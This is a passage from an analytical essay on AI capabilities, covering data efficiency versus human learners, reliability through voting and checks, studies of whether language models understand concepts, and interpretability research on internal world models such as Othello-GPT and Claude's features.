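The teenager in Sutskever's example learns to drive in about ten hours, which is 300 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have covered about 900,000 times that distance without a driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a post in which Waymo described an earlier total of 220 million miles as more than 250 human lifetimes of driving.

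These figures don't measure how much data Waymo needed to learn to drive, because most of the miles came from carrying passengers after the cars could already drive. The figures also leave out the company's test drives and simulated miles, which would widen the gap.

The teenager's ten hours leave out about sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive, as well as whatever evolution supplied. After ten hours, the teenager is also a worse driver than Waymo's system is now. A fair comparison would measure how much practice each needs to reach the same crash rate, and the average person may never match Waymo's, however much they practice.

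Waymo can learn a skill once and copy it to every car, so its data per driver falls as the fleet grows, while each teenager has to start again. But a teenager who learns in Phoenix can drive in a snowy city the following winter, badly at first, without anyone preparing a map. Waymo's record doesn't show how its cars would manage there. The driving evidence therefore supports Sutskever's claim that people learn more from less data, although the raw ratio of miles makes the estimate of the gap look far more precise than it is.

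### Which work can engineers make dependable?

The best tasks for building a reliable system from an unreliable model are those where a program can check the answer, such as formal proofs, or conversions between data formats that a program can reverse and compare with the original. On these tasks, the model can be wrong most of the time and the system can still be reliable, as long as each attempt takes little time and compute.

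Long routine jobs are also promising if people can write down the procedure and split it into small steps whose results a program can compare. Processing standard forms might qualify. For a vote among the model's repeated answers to work, the model must be more likely to give the right answer at each step than any particular wrong one. Someone has to look for the few steps where it isn't, because adding votes there would make a wrong answer more likely to win.

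Jobs without a clear way to check the results can still be automated, as driving has been, if companies do them often enough to measure rare failures, can pause them safely and can call on a person. Customer refunds below a fixed amount are one example. Self-driving cars also show how long such a project can take when mistakes are dangerous.

The method is weakest on work such as choosing a research direction, negotiating a merger or running a project whose goals change along the way. There are no known correct answers to check against, each case differs from the last, and the steps aren't known in advance. A model that misunderstands the situation will probably misunderstand it again when asked to vote or to review its own work, so better results have to come mainly from a better model or from people.

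So reliability is less of an obstacle to useful AI than Sutskever's argument suggests, but it remains an obstacle to general AI as long as people have to design new checks, maps and procedures for each job. Meyerson and colleagues report an early attempt to have models build this support themselves, in which agents proposed ways to split up a multiplication, voted on them and combined the results. The system got every five-digit problem right and 95% of the six-digit ones. Any calculator can check a multiplication, so the harder test is whether models can divide up a job when nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like.

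## Does a correct answer show that a model understands?

Votes and retries can correct a model's slips but not its misunderstandings, and a model that misunderstands something can still give right answers. Examiners have the same problem with students and deal with it by asking a few well-chosen questions. For example, a student who can explain what a sonnet is can almost certainly recognise one. Researchers have found that this kind of inference often fails for language models. They disagree about what the failures mean, partly because they use the word "understanding" for different things.

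### What people mean by understanding

In everyday work, understanding a concept means being able to use it. Someone who understands compound interest can explain it, recognise it in a loan agreement and work out what happens when the rate changes. Tests of behaviour can measure these abilities, which are usually all an employer needs.

Some researchers also require a connection between words and the things they stand for. A child learns "hot" partly by touching a radiator, while a model trained only on text learns it only from other words. The question of how symbols get their meaning is known as the symbol grounding problem. Understanding can also mean the conscious experience of following what somebody is telling you. People usually have all of these together, so examiners don't need to separate them. A machine might be able to use a concept without that experience, or without any contact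 with the thing itself.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room, the best-known argument about whether machines understand. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand anything, since the computer does nothing that he doesn't do in the room.

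The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole, including the rule book and his notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the story misleads people by making the rules sound simple, when a program that could hold such a conversation would need memory and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Whoever is right, the argument is little use against general AI in the economic sense, because Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect.

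Emily Bender, a co-author of *The Myth of AGI*, and Alexander Koller proposed a different thought experiment in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the islanders. This works for small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means.

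The octopus, unlike Searle's room, eventually gives a bad answer, so researchers can test the argument's prediction. The main reply is that the octopus hadn't read enough. Text carries a lot of information about how the world works, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of bears and sticks can give sensible advice without having seen either. Many current models also learn from images, which Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover. The reply is convincing for familiar emergencies but less so for situations that nobody has written about, where a grasp of meaning would help most.

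Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the disagreement over whether models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. Among the sceptics, according to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Bender and Koller completely reject the idea that models understand, while Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis are less categorical and collect mistakes that they take as signs of missing understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer did not take a side, but concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's.

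### Why right answers from a machine are weaker evidence

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that looks up its replies in a table covering every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any conversation test of that length, yet hardly anyone would say it understands. Nobody could build the machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. But a benchmark with a thousand fixed questions is small enough for the questions and answers to appear in a model's training data, so the model could answer them from memory.

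Even answers that aren't memorised leave room for doubt about whether a model understands. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that any finite list of correct sums fits more than one rule. If a child has only added numbers below 57, the results fit both addition and a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 otherwise. Nobody worries about this with children, because children don't misunderstand addition that way.

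Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned that observation into a framework for testing. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, with $f^*$ as the correct one. People misunderstand in a limited number of ways, which make up a set $F_h$. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will give the wrong definition and also write haikus that are wrong in the same way. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for any $f$ in $F_h$,

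$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$

A keystone is a set of questions about a concept, chosen so that no person who misunderstands the concept could get all of them right. Passing it shows that a language model understands the concept only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. When a model passes the keystone but still has the concept wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

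### Defining a concept and then misusing it

The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the University of Chicago, used definitions as their keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether a model could use the concepts it had correctly defined. In one example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, correctly replies that the word doesn't rhyme.

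The table shows how often models gave wrong answers about concepts that they had defined correctly.

| Task | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets given constraints | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples in the classification task. The published rate is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1.

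Another test measured how often models contradict themselves. A model wrote an example that did or didn't fit a concept, then judged that example in a separate session. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly as often. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so only about 2% of the time. These rates are half the published scores. R1 did worse than average at editing examples, however, so reasoning models aren't always better.

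The study's biggest weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Teachers have reason to doubt this, since many economics students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that the tasks might be too hard for people too, but answered it only with examples of mistakes that they judged no person who understood the concept would make.

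They also considered whether defining a concept correctly is too weak a test of understanding. In a simulation, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well before it passed, and found that this improved its later performance only modestly. But they measured that performance by whether the model then answered ten more questions. If it had to get all ten right, a model that is right 90% of the time on each would succeed only about 35% of the time, so the measure would make a fairly good grasp look poor.

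Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples of psychological biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, labelled by behavioural scientists hired online. When a model disagrees with them about a stranger's motives, it is harder to be sure the model is wrong than when it misidentifies a rhyme.

The framework also counts any wrong answer after a passed keystone as a misunderstanding, even if it was only a slip. This matters most in the study's automated test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded its own answers. In 31% of cases, the grade conflicted with what the answer was meant to be. Mancoridis and colleagues double this rate, as before, and treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding. In their published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers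 were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would also lose count there.

### The same test on newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell and Krakauer also wrote the survey of the understanding debate.

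Someone who has worked out a rule should be able to do more with it than produce one output. Beger and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could also write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

On 400 puzzles from the original ARC training set, the three American models got 84–89% of the ordinary answers right. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all the other tests was much lower, ranging from 21% to 58% across all five models. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63%, but passed all the other tests on 39% of the puzzles, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and nearly twice as many as MiniMax M2.5. A model's ordinary score is therefore a poor guide to how flexibly it can use a rule.

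Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, just as pass^k requires an agent to succeed on every attempt. The models scored 7 to 19 percentage points higher than they would have if their results on the five tests were independent, since puzzles that are easy in one test tend to be easy in the others.

Some of the rest is inconsistency between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. To see how much the variety of tests added, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but repeating one test would have exposed most of the failures. Without the test of inventing a valid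 pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, then, an apparent failure to understand a rule may be largely the run-to-run variation that researchers also find in AI agents. The sample is small, and it includes only puzzles that GPT-5.4 had handled well.

Beger and colleagues also conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer can't match the output of a correct program. The 21% probably reflects programs that passed the check but aren't right in every case. It would be more useful to know how often a model that has written a correct program fails the other tests. Each test also ran in a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again and never saw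 the program it was contradicting.

The more worrying result is that no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand. Developers had reportedly trained some of these models on the original ARC puzzles, which would have inflated the earlier scores, but Beger and colleagues also judge the new puzzles to be harder. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way. Nobody measured how many people would pass all five tests, one of which is to write a computer program. The team also ran the models mostly at low reasoning settings to save money.

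### Changing the numbers in a school maths problem

An older way to check for memorised answers is to change details that shouldn't matter. GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems.

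Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. One explanation for the lower scores is that some of the original questions were in the training data. Accuracy also varied between versions of the same questions, by more than 12 percentage points for one small model and about 15 for another. Changing the names in the questions lowered accuracy only a little, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

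Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models' accuracy on math word problems fell by up to 65% when the problems included a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about how many apples someone picked might mention that a few of them were small. Showing the models several worked examples of the same question didn't fix this. The researchers suspected that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

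Later work has weakened part of this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The drop on the new versions was statistically significant for only 8 of them. The new versions also tended to contain larger whole numbers than the originals, which partly or fully explains the drop for several of those 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the number ranges and thought they were not a problem. Among models with a robust drop, some made arithmetic errors, some lost track of which quantity was which, and only two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

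That re-analysis mainly undermines the result about changed numbers. The effect of irrelevant sentences is better supported, at least in small models. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to maths problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of one model with 3 billion weights fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, and the best of them, Qwen 3-8B, reached 71.4% overall. But they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points and wrote about five times as much text per problem. These models are much smaller than companies' flagship models, so the results don't show how a model like GPT-6 Astra would do.

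In formal mathematics, rewording now has a modest effect. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) tested three small proof-writing models on equivalent versions of the same theorems. One model proved 58.9% of the original statements and 56.0% of the rewritten ones on a single attempt. With eight attempts, it proved 77.5% and 76.7%. All the models did slightly better on the original wording, but a drop of less than three points is little evidence that they had memorised the theorems without being able to prove them.

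### The Illusion of Thinking

A related Apple team tried to avoid memorised questions altogether by using puzzles whose difficulty can be raised step by step. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles. The Towers of Hanoi takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. The team compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with versions that answer directly.

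On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well under the output limit. When the researchers put the solution method for the Hanoi and checkers puzzles in the instructions, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still fell to nearly zero at about the same size. They concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

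Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted every failure on such puzzles against the models. Lawsen also argued that the models knew how to solve the Towers of Hanoi but chose not to write out every move, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

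In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Towers of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they kept their main result. The models began to fail at Towers of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, which takes 100 to 250 moves. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (fragments of text) per move, that is under 3,000 tokens, and most of the models could write 64,000. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and cutting a long list short would not explain an illegal move that early.

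Compounding errors explain some of the collapse. A constant error rate of 1.7% per move would make half of all attempts go wrong by move 40 and leave only about 1% without a mistake at move 255. But the same rate would give only 58% success with five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect. The model also got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, perhaps because it had more disks to keep track of.

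Lawsen's Hanoi program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because it is a standard programming textbook exercise that a model could recall. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar objection to letting models use tools at all, citing Searle's Chinese room. They argued that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown any grasp of calculus. That objection is fair if the question is what the model can do by itself. An employer would care more about what the model can do with a computer, and on that question the old reply to Searle, that one should judge the whole system, has some force.

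### What the re-runs found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and partly supported each side. To test the output-limit explanation, they asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that output limits were not the problem, since none of its models' Hanoi answers were cut off.

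The River Crossing results were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions. Gemini also had little trouble when the boat held two. This weakens the revised Apple paper's defence of its River Crossing result, which was that models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Gemini, a different reasoning model, could solve such puzzles, so the early failure wasn't a limit of reasoning models in general.

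The Hanoi failure isn't one either, at least when people supply the plan and split the work into single moves, as they did for GPT-4.1 mini's million-move run.

Newer models still fail on long chains of reasoning when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems that get longer as a depth setting increases. At a depth of 15, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus got 6. At 127, each got 3 out of 100, and at 255 they got one right in 200 attempts combined. When a model could write and run code, accuracy at high depth was 88%, even with failed requests counted as wrong answers. Unlike the Hanoi program, the code had to solve a problem created for the experiment, so the improvement is harder to attribute to recall.

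Telling a model the method doesn't prevent the breakdown either, as the Apple team had found. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, lists of numbers and asked whether all of them were positive. The instructions told it to read from left to right and change the answer to "false" at the first number that isn't positive. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A model that can state a rule and follow it for twenty steps but not for two hundred understands the rule in some sense, but not as a dependable worker would.

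### How people do, and what a failure shows

People also fail when the wording changes. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked with, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people had to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but only about one person in ten finds it. In a later version, the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards showed drinks and ages. Most people then chose correctly, although the logic was the same.

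Irrelevant information misleads people too. Around 1980, researchers in France told primary-school children that a ship carried a certain number of sheep and goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. People probably make such mistakes because their ability is tied to familiar situations, and in the children's case to the habit of expecting every number in a school problem to matter. Few people would conclude that the children couldn't add, or that adults don't understand the word "if".

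If a model does worse when the wording changes, its original score overstated how far its ability carries over, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on real requests. But a drop from 59% to 56% is much less serious than a drop from 54% to 13%, and neither means that the model has no grasp of the subject. A wrong answer may come from a missing concept, a slip, harder numbers or a mistake in the answer key, and each needs a different remedy. These tests also don't show whether a model has conscious experience, since Searle's room would pass them all.

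A correct answer can also be misleading. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Models that tend to answer "yes" can score deceptively well, so the paper also required them to supply values that make every condition true, which a program can check.

A convincing test would repeat each question in the same wording to measure how much a model's answers vary anyway, check that the changed questions are no harder, and give people the same questions under the same conditions. Beger and colleagues repeated some questions, and the statistical re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic checked difficulty, but neither Beger and colleagues nor Mancoridis and colleagues ran a formal study with people. So the studies support the claim that models' abilities are less general than their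 scores suggest. They don't yet support the stronger claim that people would do much better on the same tests, which the argument for new ideas relies on when it compares models with people.

Tests also can't show how a model arrives at an answer. One model might match the question to similar text while another works through an internal representation of the problem, and their answers might differ only on a case that nobody thought to test. Researchers have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

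## Do models form an internal picture of how the world works?

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. Newton had what AI researchers call a world model, an internal representation of how some domain works that supports prediction in new situations. Someone who knew only Kepler's ellipses could usually predict where planets would be, but not how a dropped apple would fall.

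Language models also learn by predicting, which could give them world models or only separate tricks that fail when a problem changes slightly.

### Why accurate prediction doesn't settle it

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved that a model which always predicts exactly the right set of possible next steps must have recovered the rules of its domain. But a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, because columns are rarely full.

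So researchers can search the network for something that represents the board or the map, then change it to see whether the output changes. They can also give the trained model a new task and see what carries over. Most of the evidence for world models comes from searching inside networks, while most of the evidence against them comes from new tasks.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games. The network saw each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers also picked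 one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained a probe, a second small network that takes the numbers inside Othello-GPT partway through a game and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of them wrong on an untrained network.

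A good probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked just as well on positions that can't arise in legal play, which no training game could have contained. This is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like an internal board.

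Follow-up work supports the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that an even simpler probe could read the board if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by whether they were black. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found a representation of the board layout in seven language models.

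The accuracy of the internal board depends on the training data, though. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from human championships. Its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe was wrong about 9.4% of squares. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on both networks, the one trained on random games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. They see this as part of a pattern in which networks learn more structure from random data than from real data. But the championship network had fewer than a hundredth as many games to learn from, which may explain the difference.

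### Planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT does only one thing, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. A single neuron in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which, and checked the result by suppressing or strengthening them in the original model.

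Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model reasoned in two steps, but it also used an association that skipped the Texas step.

Although the model produces one word at a time, it also planned ahead when it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. The researchers then added features for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the line ended with the added word, and the earlier words changed to lead up to it.

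These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in only about half the poems. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but not how often it uses them.

### Concepts the model doesn't put into words

A newer method covers more recent Claude models. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to a model's internal state affects the words it is likely to produce, now or later in the text:

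$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final state at the same position or a later one, which determines the next word. Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than ones that matter in only one sentence. Multiplying an internal state by $J_\ell$ gives a ranked list of words for such concepts.

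When the model is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in this list, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

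They also tested whether different parts of the network use the same representation. Swapping the representation of France for that of China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together. Using one representation for many purposes is close to what people mean by grasping a concept. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

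Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active of these word directions at each position in the text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it failed nearly all the questions with an unstated middle step. It did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it didn't have to keep the intermediate results in its internal state.

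In another experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish passage changed its answer about which language the passage was in. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The model therefore seems to hold information about the language in more than one form and to use different forms for different tasks. Something similar might explain why models that define a concept correctly then misuse it, as in the tests of understanding, but the experiment didn't examine that.

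Anthropic was again studying its own models, although outsiders have examined the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the "global workspace" comparison, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report evolved partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

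### Directions across Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that gives good directions has an internal map of the streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes as lists of moves, such as north or east, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They then trained networks from scratch to predict the next move, using shortest routes, shortest routes that allow for varying traffic, or random wandering.

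If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the same moves should be possible from there. The "same place" score in the table measures how often the network treats two such routes alike. Even one continuation that the network allows after one route but not the other counts as a failure. Some continuations are legal in one situation but not in another, and the "different places" score is the share of these that the network gets right. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones to imitate detours.

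| Training routes | Next move legal | Same place | Different places | Trips completed | With 1% detours | With 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and a simple probe of its internal state could usually identify which intersection it had reached. But when each move had a 1% chance of a detour, roughly a third of its trips failed. The training routes averaged about 38 moves, so roughly a third of trips would have included at least one detour, which suggests that almost any detour made the trip fail.

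The researchers also drew the street map implied by the routes that the random-wandering network produced. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The network trained on random wandering was by far the best of the three, and it completed 74% of trips even when detours replaced three quarters of its moves. Random wandering covers places and turns that a shortest route never would. However, this network also trained on about 39 times as much text as the one trained on shortest routes and had about 17 times as many weights, so the variety of its routes may not be the only reason it did better.

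### What carries over to a new task

An overlapping team (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) developed a more general test, the inductive-bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A few examples fit many rules, as in Kripke's addition example, so a learner has to lean towards some of them. This leaning is its inductive bias. A network with a world model should lean towards rules that fit that model.

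For a board game, let $\phi(x)$ be the board that results from a list of moves $x$. The researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, give the network a small set $D$ of 100 examples to learn from, and look at its predictions $\hat m_D(x)$ for other lists of moves. They repeat this 100 times with new labels and calculate

$R = \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')]$

$D_{\mathrm{IB}} = 1 - \Pr[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')]$

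$R$ is high if the network gives the same answer for two orders of moves that lead to the same board, and $D_{\mathrm{IB}}$ is high if it gives different answers for different boards. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect.

On Othello, a network trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $D_{\mathrm{IB}}$. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training did not improve either score. The trained network was more likely to confuse two boards when both had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one of the other networks to output the whole board, its boards often had discs wrong but still had the right set of legal moves, which was enough for the task it had learned.

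In the same study, the trained Othello network was right 95.6% of the time on new tasks that depend on the board, such as working out which colour has more discs, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. So the trained network had learned something about the board that carried over to these tasks, even though the probe's randomly labelled boards hadn't shown this.

### Orbits without gravity

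The study's best-known experiment tested whether a network could get from Kepler to Newton. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. It was extremely accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$

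where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. One result was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. A simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities gave predictions from which the program recovered Newton's law every time.

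Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The result doesn't fully support this, because all five samples came from one network's predictions on one test set. The changing formulas are better evidence that no simple formula fits those predictions.

The network couldn't infer a planet's own mass from its path, because that mass had no effect on the path in these simulations. To make the comparison with the simple method fair, the researchers included two force values from every test system in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The fitted formula was then $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, although the force does grow with one mass and shrink with distance.

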